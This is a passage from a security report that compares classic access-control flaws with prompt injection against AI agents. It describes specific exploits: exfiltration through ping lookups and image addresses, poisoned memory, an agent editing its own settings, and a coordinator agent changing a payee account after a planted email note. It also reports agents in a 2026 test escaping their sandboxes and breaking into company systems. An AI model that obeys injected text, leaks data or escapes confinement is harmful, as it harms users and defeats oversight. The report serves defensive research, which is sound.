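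This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, each with the same 1 percent chance, but in practice they may not be. If a checker always gives the same answer to the same message, sending one failed message 100 times is no better than sending it once. But attackers can also learn from each refusal and use automated search to find harmless-looking wordings that get through. Once they find one, they may be able to use it against every customer with the same checker. The formula is best read as an illustration of how quickly a small error rate adds up, and it probably underestimates the risk from a skilled attacker.

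A defence can depend on chance and still be strong. An attacker could try to guess a 128-bit encryption key at random, but even billions of guesses would have a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers can calculate that chance and give reasons to believe no shortcut exists. Developers can measure how often a model fails on the attacks they have collected, but they cannot use that rate to bound how often it will fail on attacks they have not seen.

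Human guards make mistakes too, but a guard would notice someone who came to the door 500 times. An attacker can make 500 attempts on an agent in an afternoon, or practise on a separate account with the same product and send the victim only the version that worked. Limits on failed attempts, an old remedy for password guessing, do little against practice on a separate account.

### Moving the checks outside the model

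*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes leaving the model out of the trusted computing base. Operating systems are designed as if any program might be hostile, and an agent's designers can treat the model the same way. The model requests an action, and ordinary software with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. The checks can be in several places, such as the software that runs the tools and the gateway to the internet, as long as every action has to pass through at least one of them.

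This can work well when the rules are right. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent's explicit rules for tool calls cut the attack success rate in one set of tests from 41.2 to 2.2 percent. But somebody has to write the rules, and the right permissions change with each task. If a language model writes them, the uncertainty returns because the model may get the rules wrong.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any barrier. OpenAI's internal tests in 2026 gave this some support. The agents, which had some safeguards turned off, had no direct access to the internet but could use a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to make outside requests and to pass messages between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

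*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the checks on direct connections did not cover requests that the package service made for the agents. This was a failure of complete mediation. The shared service also violated the principle of least common mechanism, and the problem was much the one Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about in 1975. The incident shows how hard it is to find every route past a barrier outside the model, especially when the program behind it is actively looking for one, but it does not show that such barriers are useless.

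### Clicks, tool calls and web requests

A check also needs enough information to tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. In the earlier example, an agent has to comment on one issue in GitLab's issue tracker. The table compares three places where software could check what the agent does.

| Level | What the check has to work with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | A click at a certain point on the screen, then some typing | The same click could post a comment or delete the project, depending on what is on the screen |
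| Tool calls | "Add this comment to issue 745" | Clear for a specialised tool, but a general tool may only show "run this command" |
| Web requests | A message to the tracker's server to add a comment to issue 745 | The website's developers need to explain what each kind of request does |

Christodorescu and colleagues think it makes no sense to write rules about clicks. They describe ceLLMate, a system that lets a browser agent click freely but checks the resulting web requests. Whatever the agent does on the screen, it can change the tracker only by sending a request, and the request identifies the issue and the action.

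Older systems had layers that made checking every access easier. An operating system can stop a browser from writing to certain folders, and the browser can decide which stored login details to send to which website. Each layer has the information it needs for its checks. An agent goes almost directly from a request in ordinary language to a low-level action. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" makes sense to the user, but the software that handles network traffic cannot recognise sensitive data.

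An attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exploited this gap. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running *ping*, which tests whether another computer is responding. Ping first looks up that computer's name in the internet's directory system. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server. The approval rule treated ping as harmless, even though it could leak data depending on the name it was given.

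### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real agents and chatbots, and recorded which of five security principles each one violated. Two of them, complete mediation and least privilege, come from Saltzer and Schroeder's list. Tamper resistance is Anderson's first requirement, extended to the whole trusted computing base. Secure information flow covers the kind of leak that Bell and LaPadula addressed. The fifth principle is to design for human mistakes.

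| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 of 11 | The ChatGPT app sent a user's conversations to an attacker's server inside the address of an invisible image |
| Least privilege | 6 of 11 | The coding agent Devin could open its entire file system to the internet with a tool meant for testing |
| Complete mediation | 3 of 11 | A script in coded form got past DeepSeek's input filter and stole the user's login token |
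| Tamper resistance | 2 of 11 | The coding agent Amp changed its own settings so that an attacker's commands would run automatically |
| Designing for human mistakes | 2 of 11 | A web page persuaded an agent to copy a malicious command and run it |

Every attack violated at least two of the principles. The written descriptions differ slightly from the table for three attacks. Using the descriptions instead would change most of the counts by one but leave information flow at 11.

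The counts are less useful as a guide to how common each failure is. Ten of the 11 attacks came from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who is also a co-author, and many aimed to steal data. The information-flow category is also very broad. It includes both private data going out and a stranger's instructions coming in, so almost any successful prompt injection would count.

An old control is enough to stop the Amp attack. Amp's developers could prevent the agent from changing the settings file, as Anderson's tamper-proof requirement already called for. The ChatGPT attack is harder to prevent. A malicious web page planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory, and the app then treated it as the user's own preference. Biba's rules would forbid untrusted text from entering a trusted memory, but users may want the app to remember useful things it has read. Software that tries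 to separate useful text from harmful text usually relies on another model, which has the same risk of error. OpenAI responded by checking the addresses the app connects to, which makes it harder to get data out but does not keep a stranger's instructions out of the memory.

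## Programs that act with someone else's authority

A reference monitor can decide whether a program may open a file, but it cannot determine whose purpose the program is serving. This mattered on shared machines because people regularly ran other people's programs. A program's owner might use it to collect the data a user gave it, or a user might get the program to do something the user had no right to do.

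### A borrowed program that leaks

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service has to read the data it works on. The *confinement problem* is how to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint.

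The service could keep the data until its owner next ran it, write it to a file the owner could open, or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the customer's bill, since the owner received a copy. Even without these, it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the machine could read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a *covert channel*, one not intended for communication.

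A program needs the operating system even to read a file, so it isn't practical to stop leaks by forbidding the service to call any other program. Lampson proposed more practical rules. The service must keep nothing in memory between runs, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. Where a channel has to stay open, the customer decides what goes into it. For example, the customer could work out the bill from the vendor's published rates, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. Covert channels were harder to deal with, since the system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide the pattern of its activity, and some customers might prefer to tolerate a small leak.

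By this report's standard, confinement was a new problem when machines became shared. Even with access checks and cleared storage fully applied, a program could still leak information through the bill for its use or through changes in the machine's speed.

Agents have leaked data in similar ways. The ChatGPT app hid a user's conversations in the address of an invisible image, much as Lampson's program could hide data in its bill. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, the sandboxes confined the agents but not the package service they could call, which broke Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. Lampson's customer worried about the program's owner, whereas an agent's developer may be entirely honest and the leak may start with a stranger's email.

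### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story is about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
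2. Staff changed the compiler to record which language features customers used. It wrote these statistics to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held BILL, the company's billing records.
4. A customer learned the name BILL and gave it as the file for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file.
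5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every access check worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and it could not specify to the operating system whose it was using. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a deputy being someone who acts with another's authority.

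The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the compiler received its new permission. The obvious repairs had problems. Making the compiler refuse every file name in SYSX would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX would remain exposed, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever somebody added another. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two.

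Hardy concluded that the remedy was a *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants access to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. The customer hands over a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output, instead of typing the file's name. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot send the output there, even if they know its name. The compiler uses the company's capability to write its statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, so it never has to work out whose authority applies.

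Hardy, who worked for a company that had built a system entirely on capabilities, reported that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with permission lists. But Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to a traditional design could combine the disadvantages of both.

### A browser that is already logged in

The web let strangers exploit the same flaw. When a user logs in to a site, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie saves the user from typing a password for each page. In *cross-site request forgery*, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in.

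*Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) explains the attack with an imaginary email site. A hostile page contains an image whose address is the email site's command for sending a message, with the recipient and text filled in. The browser requests that address to load the image and automatically attaches the user's cookie. The email site sends the message because the cookie is valid, but the cookie only identifies the browser and doesn't show whether the user wanted to make the request.

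Zeller and Felten found that an attacker could use this method against customers of ING Direct, a large American savings bank. The attacker could open a new account in a customer's name, move the customer's savings into it and send the money on. Encrypting the connection did not prevent this, because the forged requests came from the customer's own browser. People already called this kind of forgery a "confused deputy attack", among other names.

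Networking had made the flaw easier to exploit and exposed more people to it. The Tymshare customer needed an account on the machine and had to learn the name of a particular file. On the web, anyone who could attract visitors to a page could try the attack on all of them. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) put the cost of the necessary web address, certificate and server at $10.

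The most popular defence was for the site to put a secret token in its forms and reject any request without it. Browsers stop one site's pages from reading another's, so the hostile page cannot copy the token. The token works partly like a capability, because a request must now include something the attacker cannot get just by knowing an address.

Zeller and Felten thought that a site could protect itself completely with changes on its own server, but Barth and colleagues found that many sites made mistakes, such as leaking the token or leaving it off their login forms. Sites could instead check a header, a line that browsers add to a request, for the name of the page the request came from. Barth and colleagues tested this with advertisements shown in 283,945 browsers and found that the header was often missing from unencrypted requests. They proposed a new header that would name only the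 site and so reveal less about the user. In *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (2013), Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues still ranked the attack among the top threats on the web.

### Tools that can open too many files

Some agent tools have almost exactly the compiler's flaw. A user may run an MCP server on a laptop to give an agent access to a code project. The user approves a call to one of the server's tools, but the server has permission to open any file the user can. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, studied what happens when an attacker's text influences the file name the agent passes to such a tool.

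In one case, the tool was supposed to add a project's files to the next saved version, but it also accepted the name of a file outside the project, such as one containing a password. A second tool, which displayed pending changes, then returned that file's contents to the agent.

Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 MCP servers, selected candidates for testing and confirmed 150 flaws. Their reports to developers led to 13 security advisories, some about Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. For all 150 flaws, a sandbox that restricted the server to the files it needed stopped the leak and still let an ordinary request succeed. The researchers counted only cases that passed this test, so the result does not show that a sandbox would fix every flaw of this kind. But the old control does work on many real tools without disabling them, which suggests that this part of the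 threat has carried over to AI agents.

### One GitLab issue, two requests

An agent can itself also be a confused deputy, even if all its tools are sound. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. An agent working in a logged-in browser has the user's cookie, and a secret token in the form does not help because the agent opens the site's real page and fills in the real form.

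Least privilege is one answer, but the permissions have to change with the task. In Christodorescu and colleagues' extended GitLab example, the user asks for a comment on issue 745 and then adds "summarize issue 745 for me". The table compares the two requests.

| Permission | Comment on the issue | Summarise the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
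| Open another issue that 745 depends on | No | Perhaps |
| Use the rest of GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

Another of their examples explains the "perhaps". While reading issue 745, the agent finds that it depends on a second issue and decides to summarise both, which may be what the user wanted. But whoever wrote the reference to the second issue could have pointed to a confidential one instead. The right permissions therefore depend on the same text they are supposed to guard against.

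The change of task also causes a problem. The developer could erase everything the agent has read and work out new permissions from the user's new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses whatever it learned during the first task. If the agent keeps that material, strangers' comments remain in the text and could influence a model choosing the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing permissions in a language precise enough for software to calculate how each addition changes the agent's overall access. This would show that the access had grown, but somebody would still have to decide whether the user wanted that.

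A developer cannot settle all this before release, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed program to inspect. The model chooses its steps after reading the request and changes them as it learns more. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) draw the same contrast with traditional software, which carries out prewritten instructions, in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. The developer could grant every permission that any GitLab task might need, but that would repeat Tymshare's mistake of letting the compiler write anywhere in SYSX.

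Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose issuing capabilities separately for each task. A policy system outside the agent would specify what types of data may go where and for what purpose, and could later withdraw the permission. They accept that fixed rules cannot judge every case. A user's medical details may be appropriate for a health service but not for a restaurant booking. Their design therefore sends some decisions to a second check that considers the context and can use a language model. That model may make mistakes, like any other model used as a monitor.

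### Removing one ingredient

Another approach is to accept that an agent may be misled and to limit what it can do when that happens. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With all three, a prompt injection can make the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker.

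GitHub's official MCP server provided all three. It could read public issues that anyone could file, read the user's private code, and propose changes to a public project, where the attacker could see them. Vendors usually fixed such attacks by blocking the channel through which data could leave. Willison points out that they cannot do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, and advises those users to avoid the combination. His advice is a looser form of Lampson's isolation, since the agent can still have two of the three.

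Even that much isolation is hard to achieve because an agent can leak data in so many ways, such as by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Blocking them all would not prevent other kinds of harm. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out might still delete the user's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or its developers should have another reliable way to check its actions. The name comes from a rule for the Chromium browser project (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison,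 2025), which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. The table adds what its user would lose in each case.

| What the developer restricts | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
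| Private data | The agent runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Most of the reason for having an email assistant |
| Actions | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Unattended replies to new people |

Other agents lose less usefulness when restricted. Meta suggests that a web research agent could use a browser with no logged-in accounts. A travel assistant could be limited to visiting addresses from trusted sources, not ones it had written itself. This resembles Lampson's answer to the problem of the bill, because the agent cannot hide a secret in an address it did not write.

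Each restriction also has weaknesses. An attacker may take over a trusted sender's mailbox. Meta acknowledges that people may approve actions without reading the warnings, and that some agents run in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things. An agent with no private data can still do damage, for instance by defacing a public page. Meta does describe the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and as a supplement to least privilege.

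The Rule of Two can also fail when agents work in teams. For *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One read email, others checked invoices and approved and made payments, and a coordinator managed the work and the bank's list of payees. Each agent on its own followed the rule, but the agents passed text to one another.

Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address, with a genuine invoice and a note with instructions for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those 23 the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test because the approvals still used the old account, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new one. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted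 or confined programs addresses this weakness because it applies to every program in the chain.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. This fix worked because the team needed only those four pieces of information from each email, so it would not help a team that had to summarise a customer's complaint.

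*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, in a model of agent teams, dividing work among 20 agents instead of 5 reduced the usefulness lost to security rules but increased the overhead of enforcing them.

### When the permissions fit the task

Alhindi also tested how much capabilities could do when each task had the right list of permissions. The test used banking and workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent ran on seL4, the small verified kernel, which let it call only the functions it had a capability for.

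The attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent had access to every function, and 7 percent of the time when it had only the functions its task needed. This restriction also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 68 to 58 percent. Alhindi found that this drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real drop.

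These results are close to a best case. The permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, which a developer would not have in advance. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also old, and another might follow planted instructions more or less often. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The kernel blocked 181 of 248 attacks, and the other 67 (27 percent) succeeded. This success rate is a better guide to what capabilities can guarantee, because it does not depend on the model resisting any attacks.

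Every attack that got through used only functions that the task needed. With the real model, about half of them sent money to the attacker through the function the agent had for paying a bill. A narrower capability could allow payment only to a particular supplier, up to a certain amount. But if the user says "pay the attached bill", the account number may appear only in the bill, which an attacker may have written.

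The confused deputy is therefore an amplified threat for agents. A program still misuses authority it has for another purpose, and capabilities still prevent much of the harm, but developers have to fit them to each task and check the whole team. The attacks that remain are new because an agent's model reads the user's request and a stranger's text together before choosing an action, so a programmer can't attach a separate capability to each. This was possible in Hardy's compiler because it had separate code for its statistics and its debugging output. The Rule of Two could stop these attacks by requiring a person to approve every payment, but then the agent could no longer pay bills unattended.

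## Data that is obeyed as instructions

Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority, but it still handled the customer's file name as data. In another family of attacks, the attacker supplies data that a system should only store, copy or display, and the system carries it out as an instruction.

The mistake is possible because nearly all computers keep programs and data in the same memory, a design that dates from the 1940s. Both are stored as numbers, and the same number might represent a letter, someone's age or an instruction to add two values. It acts as an instruction only when the processor fetches it as the next step of a program. The design is useful because a compiler has to write out a program as data before the machine can run it. But an attacker who can influence where the processor fetches its next instruction can make it run input as code.

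Databases and web browsers have the same weakness at a higher level. They read text that mixes commands with content and must distinguish the two.

### The buffer overflow

A *buffer* is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. In a buffer overflow, the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites the memory that follows. Suppose a program reserves eight memory cells for a visitor's name, and the next cell holds the location where the program should continue after copying the name.

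| Memory cells | Normal input | Input that is one item too long |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 107 | The visitor's name | The visitor's first eight items |
| 108 | 500, where the program continues | 100, the visitor's ninth item |

With the longer input, the processor goes to cell 100 and runs the visitor's first eight items as instructions, whether they print "hello" or do something harmful.

Anderson's 1972 study already described a version of this attack. One operating system did not properly check addresses when it moved data between users' memory and its own, so a user could write new code over part of the operating system. That attacker needed an account on the machine, but once computers joined networks, a stranger could send overlong input to any program that accepted messages from outside.

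*Non-executable memory* separates the two streams. The operating system marks some parts of memory as data only, and the processor stops any program that tries to run instructions from them. Ordinary PCs gained this feature in about 2003 and 2004, although Multics descriptors had included a separate execute permission decades earlier.

Marking cells 100 to 107 as data stops the visitor's instructions from running. But the visitor can still put a different number in cell 108, such as the location of an existing routine that prints the whole visitor list. Shacham (2007) showed in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* that an attacker could make a program do almost anything by chaining together short fragments of its own code, without adding any. So even with non-executable memory, data can still determine which code runs.

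The more complete remedy is to check the length of every input before copying it. Languages such as Java and Rust normally do this automatically, but much of the code in today's operating systems and browsers is in C and C++, which do not.

### SQL injection

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Early web applications often built a query by joining their own text to whatever a visitor had typed. A staff directory might send this query when someone searches for Lee:

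`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Lee'`

If the visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name too early and the database reports an error. The error does no harm, but it shows that typed text can escape from the place meant for it. A visitor who types `Lee' OR 'a' = 'a` produces a valid query with a different meaning:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Lee' OR 'a' = 'a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns everybody's number. Similar input can change or delete records.

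A *parameterised query* keeps instructions and data apart. The application sends `SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database determines the query's structure without using the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. If the name supplied is "Lee' OR 'a' = 'a", the database searches for a person with exactly that name and finds nobody.

This fix works almost completely wherever programmers use it. A parameter can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so an application that lets visitors choose how to sort a list still needs a fixed set of choices. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better default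 settings. But in 2023 criminals still used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, the reader's browser treats data as instructions. Suppose a recipe site lets visitors leave comments and copies them straight into its pages. If someone writes `<b>Lovely soup</b>`, the words appear in bold because the browser treats the tags as formatting commands. A comment can also contain a script, a small program that the browser runs. The script might only show a greeting to everyone who visits the page, but it could also read a visitor's private messages on that site or post comments in the visitor's name.

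The *same-origin policy*, the browser rule that keeps a hostile page from copying another site's secret token, also keeps the script on the recipe site from reading the visitor's bank account. But it does not protect the recipe site's own users, because the script arrives as part of the site's page and the browser gives it the same access as the owner's scripts.

The basic remedy is for the site to convert special symbols in a comment before displaying it, so that the browser prints a `<` instead of acting on it. The site has to do this correctly everywhere it displays outside text. In case it misses a place, the site can also send a *content security policy* with each page, which lists the scripts the browser may run. The browser refuses to run any others.

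These lists often failed in practice. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum et al., 2016) examined the policies on about 1.7 million hosts and found that they gave no protection against cross-site scripting on more than 99 percent of those hosts. Many policies allowed any script from a popular site that also hosted something an attacker could exploit. The paper recommended giving each of the site owner's scripts an unpredictable code that changes every time the page loads, which an injected script would not have.

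All three flaws are still common. MITRE's 2024 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses put cross-site scripting first, writing outside the bounds of memory second and SQL injection third. Networks amplified these threats but did not make them new by this report's definition, because each already had a way to separate data from instructions. Multics had execute permissions, database languages had parameters before the web, and HTML, the language of web pages, had codes for displaying special symbols.

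### A model reads everything as one text

Prompt injection is *indirect* when the attacker's text arrives in material that the model reads while working. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applicants, one of whom has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, meant for any model that a reviewer might use to do the review.

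David C warns that many experienced web developers mistake this for SQL injection, which it resembles. The important difference is in the component that reads the text. A database has separate procedures for running a command and for storing a value, so a parameterised query can send each to the right one. A language model has a single procedure, which predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and the applicant's CV all reach it as tokens in one sequence, and no part of the model is reserved for instructions.

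Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. David C considers this worthwhile, but says it imposes the idea of a boundary on a technology that has none. The markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned how to respond to them, so this defence has the same weakness as any probabilistic part of the trusted computing base. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways.

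David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer cannot repair a model the way Tymshare could have repaired its compiler with capabilities, and should design the system assuming that an attacker may gain control of any tool the model can use. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This is close to Biba's rule that a subject drops to the level of whatever it reads. David C advises that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

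### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

Even a perfect way of distinguishing instructions from data would not solve the whole problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. A programmer may ask an agent to install a package by following its manual, or an employee may ask one to complete an expense form according to the notes on the form. In each case, a stranger wrote the instructions, and an agent that ignored them would be useless for the task.

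Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to *dynamic code loading*, in which a running program fetches more code. Web pages do this constantly, and browser plug-ins and phone apps can too. Dynamic code loading has always been difficult to secure, and the usual defense is to put a boundary around the new code and limit its access. Besides the same-origin and content security policies, a browser can put outside content in an isolated frame and check that a script has not changed since the site's developer approved it.

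Browsers have two safeguards for running scripts that agents lack for the text they read. A browser usually fetches a script from a stated address over a secure connection, so it knows where the script came from. Once a sentence enters a model's input, it is hard to trace the model's next action back to that sentence's source. A browser can also run a script in a sandbox, but nobody can confine a sentence to a separate part of a model. In addition, a website's owner decides in advance which scripts the site needs, while an agent's user may give a vague request and expect the agent to work out the details from what it reads.

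Knowing the source may not be enough either. In December 2026, a developer using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider, began to get odd error messages. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some ordinary queries returned a long block of English text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text contained a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which the queries needed.

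The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the company's own service, which suggested that nobody had tampered with the messages on the way. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the messages were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would stop returning such prompts and use countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use. It attributed the messages to a high rate of requests, but in the developer's tests a single request with the tool's exact identifying text was enough to trigger them. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had.

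In this case, encryption and certificates correctly showed who had sent the message, but they could not show whether the user wanted the agent to obey it. A rule that agents should trust the user's chosen suppliers would have made the problem worse. But agents do need to act on some error messages, such as one with an instruction to wait a minute and try again.

### How often the attacks work

Measured success rates for prompt injection range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Much of the difference comes from who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

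The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed this in tests published in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark from Alhindi's experiment, which has simulated tools for office work, travel, workplace chat and banking. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the benchmark's standard attacks better than most models. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time.

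CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for. The low original figure had measured the model's resistance to old attacks.

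CAISI also repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The average was lower because some goals were harder than others. Attacks that aimed to make the agent run a malicious program often worked, while a long sequence that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom rarely did. Developers therefore need to know the success rate for each kind of harm as well as the average.

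The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a public competition sponsored by the UK institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The main result was that attackers succeeded against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms this result and the scale of the competition.

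The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most of them, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply, which is often all that users read. Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

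These are rates per attempt, but a persistent attacker needs only one success. Participants found at least one working attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate as participants made more attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. One template, with only small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so a single attacker's discovery can threaten many products.

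The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the rates are not representative of real attempts. But the competition also made attacks harder, because each one had to work in a single turn and usually had to stay hidden.

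### The latest models

Developers have since made their best models much harder to mislead. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The news site The Decoder reported that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 acted as a browser agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers.

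Safeguards outside the model provide part of the protection in finished products. VentureBeat reported that in one test of Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, single attack attempts succeeded 7.03 percent of the time without these safeguards and 2.09 percent of the time with them.

A perfect score may also mean only that the attacker was too weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used 16 AI agents working together as the attacker. The agents shared notes, saw how close each attempt had come and built on one another's best results, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

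| Model under attack | 150 attempts, weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 150 attempts, stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) | 320 attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon would have seemed immune if tested only against the weaker attacker. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted action look like a required step in the user's task. This is hard for a model to reject because real tasks do contain such steps, as with the manual and the expense form.

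The figures probably overstate the danger to a user of a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a session about booking a tutor. They wanted to know whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction when nothing in the instruction looked dangerous. A model that had begun to follow the attacker's text might still refuse to send out a password. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts at each.

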